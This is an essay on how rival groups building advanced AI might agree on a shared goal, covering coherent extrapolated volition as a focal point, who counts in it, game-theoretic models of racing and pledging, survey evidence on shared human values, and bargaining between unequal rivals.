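One of the aims Yudkowsky listed in 2004 was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Other people have no reason to want the builders to listen to Dennis. Each of them might like to own the world themselves, but the builders would delete any name from the advice they received, so nobody could ask for special treatment. The best general advice left is to ignore all such claims.

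He then imagined al-Qaeda members building the AI. They have the skill to succeed and keep all their beliefs, but are cautious enough to fear that they have made some mistake which future Muslims would regret. To find safeguards, they ask how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is useless because he would refuse. They need advice that both sides could accept, such as not trusting one's present opinions and working out what one would think after learning more. They would also want him to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims.

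This argument works only for groups that think they might be wrong. Yudkowsky set aside projects run by people like Dennis and projects without this kind of caution, then asked whether the remaining ones would have anything to fight over. He didn't know, but he thought that as long as the projects didn't know either, they could agree not to care.

A group that is certain of its values has no use for the safeguard. The imaginary terrorists accept the plan partly because they expect everyone, with enough knowledge, would come to see the truth of Islam, while the American presumably expects something else. Their optimism makes it easier for both sides to agree, even though at least one will be disappointed.

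### The argument from Alice, Bob and Carol

The claim that CEV is a focal point comes from Arbital, where Yudkowsky calls extrapolating everyone's wishes the "obvious Schelling point". His argument has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. Each would like the AI to follow their own.
2. Both need support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Alice can't get it by saying that justice requires the AI to follow her wishes, because Bob can say the same about his.
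3. Alice therefore has to convince the others that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are.
4. If Carol, Dennis and Evelyn are going to judge by their own wishes, they may as well ask for the AI to include those wishes directly. The obvious agreement is then to include everyone's.

Timing matters because nobody has yet calculated anyone's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky compares the situation to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other a million times smaller. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or be happy with a figure halfway between. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, especially if it hasn't announced an answer.

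The comparison offers limited reassurance because both scientists want to know the true mass. The one who turns out to be wrong loses nothing he cares about. If Alice and Bob want different things even after learning all the facts, whoever loses under a fair procedure still gives up something they care about.

Whether a group accepts this goal can depend on when it decides, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group expects 0.42 from a mutual race, as in the illustrative prisoner's dilemma. It thinks an AI guided by everyone's wishes is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3 to it. The average is 0.6, so the group prefers this goal to a race. If it later learns that the true value is 0.3, it would rather race, so an early agreement helps only if the groups can bind themselves to it. Yudkowsky suggests setting up commitments and checks in advance so that whoever builds the AI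 keeps to the plan. A group that already knows its values are unpopular would refuse at the start.

### Would Carol really ask for everyone?

Carol could also join forces with the people whose values are closest to hers. Suppose five equally powerful people have values along a line. Alice is at 0, Carol at 0.2, Dennis at 0.3, Evelyn at 0.9 and Bob at 1, and each wants the AI's goal to be as close as possible to their own position. If including everyone means taking the average, the goal is 0.48. Alice, Carol and Dennis would all prefer the average of their own three positions, about 0.17. If a majority is enough to build the AI, they have good reason to leave Evelyn and Bob out.

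Evelyn and Bob can respond by offering Dennis a goal of exactly 0.3. He can't do better than that, and they prefer it to 0.17. No other majority can then tempt him away, so the bargaining ends with the values of the person in the middle instead of the average.

Real disagreements are rarely about one thing, and this helps Yudkowsky's case. Suppose three groups are dividing a prize of 90, and any two can outvote the third. Two groups agree to take 45 each. The third can then offer one of them 60 and keep 30, and the group newly left out can make its own offer, so no majority is safe from a better one. After a few of these alliances collapse, a group might accept equal shares for everyone just to end the bargaining.

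Even then, including everyone doesn't settle how much each person counts. A reader commenting on Arbital listed several rules that people could reasonably defend:

- equal weight for each living person
- equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate
- weight in proportion to current influence
- equal weight for every human who has ever lived
- weight for people who would have existed in future generations

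The reader doubted that any of these was a strong focal point. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural rule would give each party enough influence that it has no incentive to defect. Equal weighting does nearly the opposite, because it takes influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. The head of a leading AI company, for example, would go from directing a model's training to having one of more than 8 billion equal shares.

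This conflict might soften if advanced AI made the world rich enough to give a comfortable life to everyone who just wanted one, since the weights would then hardly matter to them. The same reader accepted this but pointed out that many people also care about what happens in the world as a whole. Their wishes for the world compete however rich everyone becomes, and these are the wishes that divide rival groups.

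Critics have also said that CEV is too vague to be a focal point. Two strangers trying to match each other's choice might both say "everyone", but they wouldn't come up with the same procedure for extrapolating wishes. One person who had called CEV a Schelling point conceded in an online discussion that it was better described as a compromise people might reach by talking. Under this weaker claim, CEV is still a possible shared baseline.

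### Who counts as everyone?

Yudkowsky defines "everyone" as all people alive when the AI starts. On Arbital, he gives much the same reply to proposals to include various larger groups. If living people would decide, after enough thought, that animals or the dead should have a say, the AI would act on that decision. If they wouldn't, giving them a say from the start could make a mistake permanent. Animals might also have extrapolated wishes that animal lovers would regret including. A strongly committed minority could still protect animals without giving them votes, because few people would gain much from hurting them.

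But Yudkowsky recognises that the same reply would also justify the builders in extrapolating only their own wishes. They could say that if they would decide after enough thought to include everyone, the AI will do so. His reason for giving humanity a say but not animals is political. Living people can sponsor the project, tolerate it or get angry about it, which animals and the dead can't do.

That is a reason to include people who have power, but most people alive have very little. Yudkowsky also wants to include young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose the project. He gives other reasons for including them: they will live in the future that the AI shapes, ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead, their relatives might object, and leaving them out would make the boundary more complicated. These are decent reasons, but the first also applies to children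 born a year after the AI starts, and the second appeals to the kind of moral intuition that others have about animals.

AI systems would be a harder case. If an AI system could refuse to cooperate or resist being left out, the political argument would give it a claim that animals lack. But equal votes for AI systems would be easy to abuse, because a company could make a million copies of a system that shared its values. Counting only humans now alive avoids this problem. That boundary may not be the most just one, but it is conspicuous, easy to state and hard to manipulate quickly, which is probably the best argument for it.

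### Can the builders bend the method?

A neutral method protects rivals only if the builders can't steer it. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that the programmers' choices could have a huge effect on humanity's future even if they tried to be fair. Somebody has to decide what counts as knowing more, which parts of a person's character to develop and how far to extrapolate. People might also come to believe almost anything depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, in which case whoever chose the order could control the result.

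The level of agreement required matters too. If the AI needs near-unanimity before it acts, a small minority who think death is good for people could stop it from curing ageing. If the threshold is too low, 99% of people could agree to get rid of the other 1%. CEV can't be used to choose this level, because it needs one to produce its first answer. Yudkowsky began with rules that favoured caution and compromise, but decided while writing that a sufficiently strong agreement might need to be able to rewrite the starting instructions entirely. A minority that joined because it could block decisions therefore couldn't be sure of keeping that power.

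The builders also have to decide whether to look at the result before letting the AI act on it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine. If they look, they might be horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle and cancel it, but if they don't, a programming error might turn the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky suggests letting one person look and answer only yes or no, so that the builders can stop the AI but can't use what that person sees to edit the result.

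He goes further in response to a more troubling case, in which 90% of people would, even after full reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The page describes a series of checks:

1. The AI works out what everyone would want.
2. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses this only to approve or reject the first result.
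3. If the contributors reject it, the AI repeats the first step without the parts of anyone's extrapolated wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

The checks might prevent a horrible outcome, but they make the proposal less attractive to rivals. Only the contributors would have a veto, and a rival government would have to trust them not to block a result just because it went against their own values. The rival would also have to check that the code did what the builders said. As with other agreements about AI, an inspection thorough enough to confirm this might reveal how to build the system.

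### Does leaving some people out invite others to do the same?

Supporters of CEV have disagreed about whether it has to include everyone. One online essay proposed starting with a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners in fields other than peace. It conceded that all humanity was the clearest focal point, but suggested that prize winners might be one too. The essay argued that recording the minds of billions of people might be impossible, and that many would object. A small group of similar people would be more likely to agree, and a simpler project would finish sooner, leaving less time for a careless rival to build something dangerous.

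Most people who replied disliked the choice. One pointed out that the prizes reward intelligence, which CEV is supposed to add anyway, and that there was no reason to expect great scientists to be unusually good people. Another said that the prizes mostly recognise Western academic achievement, and that extrapolating the wishes of one's favourite group was equivalent to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether to defect would depend on the number of other projects, their competence and whether they were likely to reason the same way. The essayist agreed that this was a reason to include everyone if several projects were close to finishing at once.

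Choosing people by lottery, as another commenter suggested, would be a simpler solution to his practical worries. In a random sample of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 10% of humanity would nearly always get between 9.4% and 10.6% of the places. A sample of this size would be far more manageable than billions of people, and no group would be singled out for exclusion.

A bleaker objection was that the builders had no reason to include anyone but themselves, except where politics required it, because including only themselves would by definition give them the best result. The Alice and Bob argument has to overcome this objection, but it can do so only when the builders need other people.

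In a separate online debate, a defender of CEV argued with a critic about whether conflicting moral aims would lead to violence. The defender said that a team building an AI for everyone could expect support, while a team building one for itself could expect others to oppose it, discourage its funders and bomb its headquarters. The critic replied that nobody could know what everyone's extrapolated wishes would be, so he would have reason to attack the inclusive project too. He expected states that took advanced AI seriously to try to stop each other from building it, so he thought a team that wanted its project to survive would keep it secret and finish as early as possible.

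The defender was also willing to leave out people whose beliefs no evidence could change. The critic thought this might exclude many millions of religious believers, and that anyone who feared exclusion would have more reason to influence the project, stop it or start another. This fear seems to be the strongest argument against selective versions, because even if each exclusion might be defensible by itself, a group that sees others excluded has reason to wonder whether it will be next.

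### When a strong group has no need of supporters

To support his case, the defender wrote down a model of two teams. Each either pledges to build an AI for everyone or builds one for itself. On the scale used earlier, where a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, an AI for everyone is worth u, which lies between that and 1. If either team refuses to pledge, they compete. The group then succeeds with probability a, its rival succeeds with probability b, and otherwise both fail. For simplicity, assume that two teams that both pledge are certain to succeed. The payoffs are:

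- T (only the rival pledges) = a + bu
- R (both pledge) = u
- P (neither pledges) = a + b(1 − e)
- S (only this group pledges) = au + b(1 − e)

T is always above P, and P is always above S, so the type of game depends on where R falls. If u is more than a/(1 − b), mutual pledging is better for a group than being the only one to break the pledge. The game is then a trust dilemma, because a group still does better by refusing if its rival refuses. The defender was therefore wrong to conclude that cooperation was obviously correct in this case.

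The next table uses invented probabilities to show how much each group must value the shared goal to keep a pledge that its rival is also keeping.

| Stronger group succeeds | Weaker group succeeds | Both fail | u needed by the stronger group | u needed by the weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A group that is likely to win alone demands much more from the shared goal than one that is likely to lose. If competing doesn't increase the chance of failure, as in the last row, neither group would keep the pledge unless it liked everyone's values as much as its own. So the shared goal appeals to rivals partly because competing for the AI is dangerous for both.

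Trust is a problem even between equals. With enmity at 0.8 and the probabilities in the first row, a group that values the shared goal at 0.8 should pledge if it is at least 29% sure that its rival will. If it values the goal at only 0.6, it needs to be at least 78% sure.

The critic objected that a real contest would have many teams that would form alliances, hide their strength and change sides. The defender thought governments could reassure each other by making all their military and political affairs transparent. The critic considered this too unlikely to discuss. By the end, the defender was describing a single alliance that would bomb anyone who refused to join. A shared goal might give rivals less to fight about, but the defender's version still relies on force against those who prefer another goal.

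### Baselines that ask for less

The defender of CEV in that debate would also have accepted much less. He suggested an AI that would prevent human extinction and do nothing else until everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed on more. Nearly every group wants to survive, so this requires very little agreement about values.

The critic answered that an AI that prevented only extinction wouldn't stop one half of humanity from murdering the other half. It would also have to be powerful enough to stop anyone from building a stronger AI, so it would watch everyone forever while doing little good. And people could disagree about what counts as extinction. If humans gradually changed into something else, some would call it the end of the species and others would call it progress. Another participant pointed out that people already have ways of preventing mass murder without AI, so an AI that prevented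 only extinction could still be worth having.

Groups could instead agree on how they may treat each other, without agreeing on their aims. Carlsmith's paperclip collectors and their neighbours get along this way, because both obey the law. Rivals over AI could accept similar limits. A religious state and a secular company could agree not to use advanced AI to destroy or rule each other, even if they disagreed about what makes a future good and how to calculate what they would think if they were wiser.

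In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a similar idea, an AI that serves each person's extrapolated wishes separately, but rejected it as a starting point. A collective system could later decide to give individuals complete control over their own lives, but a system that began with individual control couldn't later become collective, so any mistake in its rules for how individuals affect each other would be permanent. He also worried that a six-month-old baby's wishes might not include growing up.

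Even with boundaries, groups may object to what others do inside theirs. In another online discussion, somebody proposed giving groups with incompatible values separate futures, and a critic replied that a person who cares above all that nobody is tortured can't accept a separate territory for torturers. Groups would also have to agree on where the boundaries start. Property and borders on Earth have a long history, so people at least know what to expect. But nobody owns most of the universe, and Carlsmith's utilitarians, who care about how all matter is used, would think that part the most worth arguing over. Keeping present shares favours whoever is rich or powerful now, while equal shares favour everyone else.

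Rivals might instead look for moral judgements that are focal points. Suppose people from many cultures had to say whether killing a stranger for fun is good or bad, and won a prize only if their answers matched. Presumably they would all say it was bad, including anyone who privately disagreed. Rivals could list such judgements without a theory of extrapolated wishes. But the game rewards people for predicting common opinion, so in a country where most people approved of persecuting a minority, the matching answer might be that persecution was good. Judgements that matched across rival groups would be safer than those from any one society, but there would be fewer of them.

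The proposals differ in what they require groups to accept before they start.

| Baseline | What rivals must accept | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's extrapolated wishes | a method, a membership and a result they can't predict | wherever extrapolated wishes conflict |
| Preventing extinction only | one AI that no other can overpower | nearly everything, including war |
| Boundaries between groups | limits on force, and a starting division of property and territory | treatment of people inside each boundary, and unclaimed resources |
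| Judgements everyone expects others to share | a short list of forbidden acts | everything not on the list |

A short list of prohibitions requires the least from each group. Each can see beforehand what it is giving up, and it doesn't have to trust a calculation that nobody can perform yet. Prohibitions also need less agreement than a positive plan, which is why Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be cautious about approving actions and responsive to objections. The list would need to prohibit at least causing human extinction and using AI to kill or subjugate rivals. It would still be hard to enforce, and a group that expected to win and wanted to rule would have to give up the most.

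Groups could also adopt the two ideas in sequence. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes CEV as something a project's members could agree to do after a more limited AI had removed the immediate danger. Rivals could accept prohibitions for the first stage while they kept arguing about the second. But one group might control the limited AI when the first stage ended, and it would then have much less need for the others' agreement.

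## How much do human groups agree on?

Rivals can share a baseline only if their values overlap in some way. Groups might value the same goods, such as health, freedom and loyalty. They might also rank those goods the same way when the goods conflict, or want the same future from an AI powerful enough to deliver almost anything. Most of the evidence for common human values concerns which goods people value. There is less evidence about how they rank those goods, and hardly any about which unfamiliar futures they would want.

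### The same list of goods

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether people everywhere regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. They searched archived ethnographies (anthropologists' detailed accounts) of 60 societies chosen to represent humanity as broadly as possible, and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs. Three readers then marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

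| Behaviour | Passages calling it good | Passages calling it bad | Societies where it counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 of 60 |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Bravery | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

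The one unfavourable passage describes the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, as admiring open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other passages show them approving of respect for property. The lower numbers in the last column mostly reflect gaps in the records, since societies with longer records tended to show more of the seven values.

The 961 favourable passages out of 962 are good evidence against the view that moral rules have nothing in common across cultures, but the count can overstate how much people agree. The readers recorded whether a society approved of a behaviour, but not how strongly or how many of its members agreed, and they counted a bare mention of "property rights" as approval. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who give family no special moral weight and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Movements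 like these could be parties to a dispute over AI, but they are easy to miss in a record of whole societies.

Bloom also thinks the list is too short. People everywhere have moral views about sex, and probably about how to treat the dead, and he doubts that cooperation explains them. Religious and secular groups disagree about many of these questions, and agreeing on the seven behaviours wouldn't settle them.

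The evidence is thinnest for fairness, which rivals would need if they divided the benefits of AI. Curry and colleagues found it in only nine societies, partly because they counted only cases where dividing a resource settled or prevented a conflict, and left out general praise for sharing. Their readers also disagreed far more about what belonged in this category than in any other.

Some values on the list make conflict between groups more likely. Readers were instructed to count going to war for one's group as a way of helping it, and revenge as a form of reciprocity. The rule against theft applied to stealing "from your group at least". Two societies that both prize loyalty, revenge and courage in battle have very similar values, but those values give them more reason to fear each other.

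### The same ranking when goods conflict

Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values. They had the impression that some societies put family above the wider group while others put the group first, and that some felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others cared more about keeping the group together.

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to their website to decide what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing somebody. Each dilemma offered two outcomes, and the researchers varied nine factors, including how many characters would die, their age, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

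The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, so they saved the young about three times out of four. Almost half a million people also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any average preference.

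The strength of the preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. People in individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger number of people.

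Differences in the strength of preferences matter when one preference conflicts with another. Two countries might both prefer to save the young and to save more lives, but disagree about whether to save one child or three pensioners. Official values can also differ from popular ones. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, although most visitors to the site did so. A government negotiating over AI might similarly defend principles that many of its citizens don't hold.

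The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. They were also judging accidents whose outcomes were certain, which is very different from deciding what a superintelligence should do. But the further a country is culturally from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, the more its visitors' judgments tended to differ from those of American visitors (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the answers reflect real cultural differences.

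It is unclear whether those differences are shrinking. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, cites evidence from the World Values Survey that societies generally shift towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. But in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev analysed the survey's data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart overall. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries can all move in the same direction and still grow further apart if some move faster.

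### What people say they want from AI

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 users of the company's Claude system in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories. The most common hope was doing better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (14%), help with organising life (14%) and more free time (11%). Solving large problems such as disease and poverty was the main hope for 9%.

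Each hope was shared by fewer than a fifth of the participants, but different hopes don't necessarily conflict. An AI could help one person leave work earlier and another learn trigonometry. Most of the hopes were about people's own lives, so we can learn little from them about what kind of world the participants want. The participants also all used one company's product and had been willing to discuss AI with it.

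Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025 and weighted to match the population. From a list of 17 hopes for AI, 48% chose curing diseases as one of their top three, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and it worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Majorities of both parties wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Anthropic concluded that Americans differed mostly in how strongly they held their views.

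The way a question is asked can affect how much people appear to agree. In the interviews, where people raised their own concerns, 22% mentioned jobs and the economy. In the American survey, which listed 20 possible harms, 64% said they were worried about job loss. The two groups were very different, but the list probably explains some of the gap, because people readily agree that a harm is worrying once somebody mentions it.

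Americans agreed less about who should be in charge. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government and 20% trusted international bodies. More trusted independent experts (43%), but still not a majority. People can therefore want much the same things from AI and still have no institution that most of them trust to provide those things.

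An earlier trial found a split over values themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They called this Collective Constitutional AI, and used the popular proposals to train a model. Participants agreed on most proposals, but they fell into two groups based on their votes. The proposals that did not get support from both groups included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

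### How a small difference becomes a large one

A disagreement like this may hardly matter in daily life but matter a great deal to an AI that pursues one side's values as far as it can. In an invented example, two groups both value freedom and equality, but the first gives freedom a weight of 60% and equality 40%, and the second does the opposite.

Both groups support any change that increases both freedom and equality. If a law adds 10 units of freedom and costs 5 of equality, the first group counts a gain of 4 and the second a gain of 1, so both support it. They disagree only when one value rises and the other falls by a fairly similar amount. If the same law cost 10 units of equality, the first group would count a gain of 2 and the second a loss of 2. If every mix of gains and losses were equally likely, the groups would agree on about 87% of changes.

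Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of value in any mix of freedom and equality. The first group's AI would produce only freedom, because that group values each unit of freedom more, and the second group's AI would produce only equality. Each group scores its own AI's future at 60 and its rival's at 40. If a disaster scores 0, a rival's victory is worth two-thirds as much as the group's own, so enmity is about 0.33. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with public capabilities and a lead of 0.2, this level of enmity produces a 40% risk of disaster.

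The extreme result depends on the assumption that the hundredth unit of freedom is worth as much as the first. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount of each good, the first group wants about 69 units of freedom and 31 of equality, and the second wants the reverse. Each group then considers the other's preferred future 92% as good as its own. Enmity falls to about 0.08, and with the same lead there is no need to take any risk. Whether people would be satisfied with a decent amount of each good may therefore matter more than whether they agree on the exact weights.

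The writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through a city and then split. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Alexander jokes that if each theory guided an AI without limit, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin and the believers would spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

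### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

CEV depends on people agreeing more after reflection, and there are some reasons to expect that they would. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different effects, and in that case better evidence could settle the matter. An AI could also point out mistakes in people's reasoning and present arguments they would never have thought of.

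Moorhouse and MacAskill nonetheless doubt that most people would come to want the same future. They give several reasons why today's agreement might not last:

- **Useful goods:** people with very different aims all want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what they are for. Somebody who cares only about pleasure might choose a life of uniform bliss, which would look empty to somebody who cares about satisfying a wide range of desires.
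- **Pressure to conform:** the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement that depends on social or political pressure could weaken if groups no longer needed each other's approval.
- **Little reflection so far:** two people who start together and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close. If they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

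They also think that people might not follow better moral advice even if they got it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, but they buy the present anyway. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think people are guaranteed to agree about morality, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view might seem so strange that people would ignore it or avoid learning it. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want there to be as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and what kinds of minds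 should have them.

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that an AI with slightly different values could create an almost worthless future if it had enough power. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply between humans. Some of his friends would be content for people to have wonderful experiences inside a simulation, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future that has lost its value. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be as dangerous, by Yudkowsky's standard, as an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common, but at the extreme the first group would want bliss everywhere and the second an empty universe.

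Carlsmith thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that the fragility argument may be wrong or need qualifying. He also questions whether people need to share a single set of goals. They never have, and they live together partly because laws, checks and balances, and other people's power stop anyone from imposing their own. Much of the danger in the argument depends on assuming that a single dictator rearranges the universe.

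Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. The best reply to both essays is that rivals deciding whether to race need much less agreement than that. A shared arrangement only has to be better for each group than a mutual race, which in the illustrative prisoner's dilemma is worth less than half as much as a safe victory. Each group would still be tempted to race alone, but the groups wouldn't have to want the same future to bargain.

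The reply doesn't work for groups like the utilitarians who would turn all matter into pleasure, and more reflection might only make them more certain. Most people don't seem to want anything so specific. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves describe people as liking various things and wanting more of them. But a few people with unusual ambitions could have a large influence if they ran a leading AI project.

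### Which agreements could serve as a baseline?

Nearly every group wants humanity to survive, but groups can still disagree about the danger. The Americans in Anthropic's survey worried more about criminals and surveillance than about AI "going rogue", which worried fewer than half of them. A promise to prevent extinction would change little if the people making it thought their own project was safe.

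Prohibitions also have wide support. Curry and colleagues list an older study in which people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how far to tolerate various offences and how severely to punish them. Bloom suspects that hitting a stranger in the face would be wrong in any community in the world. But many moral rules protect members of a group better than outsiders. A society that strictly forbids murder may honour soldiers who kill its enemies. Rivals therefore can't assume that a shared rule against killing or theft protects them from each other. They would have to extend it to each other explicitly, probably as much out of fear of retaliation or disaster as because they thought it was right.

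A baseline could also include some positive aims. Curing disease was the most popular hope in the American survey, and many people in the 81,000 interviews who hoped AI would help society also talked about health. A religious state and a secular company would both welcome a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and neither would have to accept the other's view of what makes a life worth living. An aim such as "the best possible human life" would force them to choose between those views. Rivals could therefore include the aims that each side can support for its own reasons, and leave out any that require them to rank their values the same way.

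Such a list would be most useful in the early years of advanced AI, while there were still diseases to cure and poor people to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect groups to run out of shared improvements eventually, perhaps in a world very different from today's. The groups would then have to negotiate over everything the list left out.

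## What can groups trade when they cannot agree?

Groups that want different futures may still be able to compromise. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems unchanged, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. They are equally likely to win, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

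They could make a deal instead. The welfarists would remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals can do without. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals or simulations that leave out the suffering. If each side valued this deal at 60% of total victory, both would get that 60% for certain instead of a gamble worth 50%.

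The deal works because each side gives up things it values little and the other values a lot. Neither has to respect the other's aims. Tomasik has serious reservations about humans colonising space, but would let others pursue it if they kept safeguards against future suffering.

He also thinks a compromise has to reflect power, however unfair that seems. No group has reason to accept less than it expects to get by fighting on. The disagreement point is what each group expects if there is no deal, and every bargain starts from it.

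### A bargain between unequal rivals

In an illustration with invented numbers, two groups are racing for control of the future's resources. Each values the future in proportion to its own share of them and sees no value in its rival's use of the rest. The race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the stronger group has an 80% chance of winning everything. Its expected share from racing is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the weaker group's is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

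Those expectations add up to 0.70, so a peaceful division leaves an extra 0.30 to share. Both groups gain from any division that gives the stronger group between 0.56 and 0.86. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here that means splitting the extra 0.30 equally, which gives the stronger group 0.71 and the weaker 0.29.

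| Risk of disaster in a race | Disagreement point | Shares for the stronger group that benefit both | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80, 0.20 | none | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.72, 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.77, 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.56, 0.14 | 0.56 to 0.86 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| 37.5% | 0.50, 0.13 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.32, 0.08 | 0.32 to 0.92 | 0.62, 0.38 |

Strangers would probably think of equal shares first, but at a 30% risk the stronger group would rather race than accept half. It would accept half only if the risk reached 37.5%. The focal division can therefore differ from the bargain that the groups' relative power supports. A higher shared risk brings the two closer, because it makes racing worse for both groups and the stronger group loses more.

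An 80–20 split, which matches the groups' chances of winning, also stands out. It benefits both groups if racing carries any risk of disaster, because each gets what it would expect from a race without that risk. The stronger group would argue for this split and the weaker for one closer to equal. The choice is harder with more than two groups. Tomasik lists three ways to extend the theory to larger bargains, which can produce different divisions, and suggests that one of the three might eventually become a Schelling point.

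Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If a race carries a 30% risk, a stronger group that thinks it would win 90% of the time expects 0.63 from racing, and a weaker group that thinks it would win 60% of the time expects 0.42. No division can give them both that much, because the two figures add up to more than 1. At this level of risk, a deal is still possible unless their estimates of winning add up to more than about 143%, whereas without any risk even slight overconfidence rules it out. A group may also hold out because it expects to become more powerful. Tomasik compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

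### Where the gains come from

In this example, all the gains come from avoiding a disaster. If a race were perfectly safe, the stronger group would be indifferent between 80% of the resources and an 80% chance of all of them. With diminishing returns, it would prefer the certain 80%. Suppose the value of a group's share is its square root, so that a quarter of the resources is half as good as all of them. An equal split is then worth 0.71 to each group. The stronger group prefers that to the 0.56 it expects from the same race, and would accept an equal split at any risk of disaster above about 12%. The Nash bargain still gives the groups about 70% and 30% of the resources, much as before, but those shares are now worth 0.83 and 0.55.

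Many people's values probably have diminishing returns to resources on this scale. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and perhaps a few backups. A deal that gives her a tiny share of the universe is nearly as good for her as winning all of it, and far more certain.

Groups can also gain from trade when they value resources differently. Suppose there are equal amounts of stars and planets. The stronger group gets 0.75 from having all the stars and 0.25 from having all the planets, and the weaker group values them the other way round. If each takes the resource it prefers, both get 0.75. The Nash bargain is almost the same, giving the stronger group all the stars and about 3% of the planets. A simple rule such as "stars for us, planets for you" could therefore be both a focal point and a bargain that the stronger group has no reason to reject, even though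 both groups still value each resource linearly.

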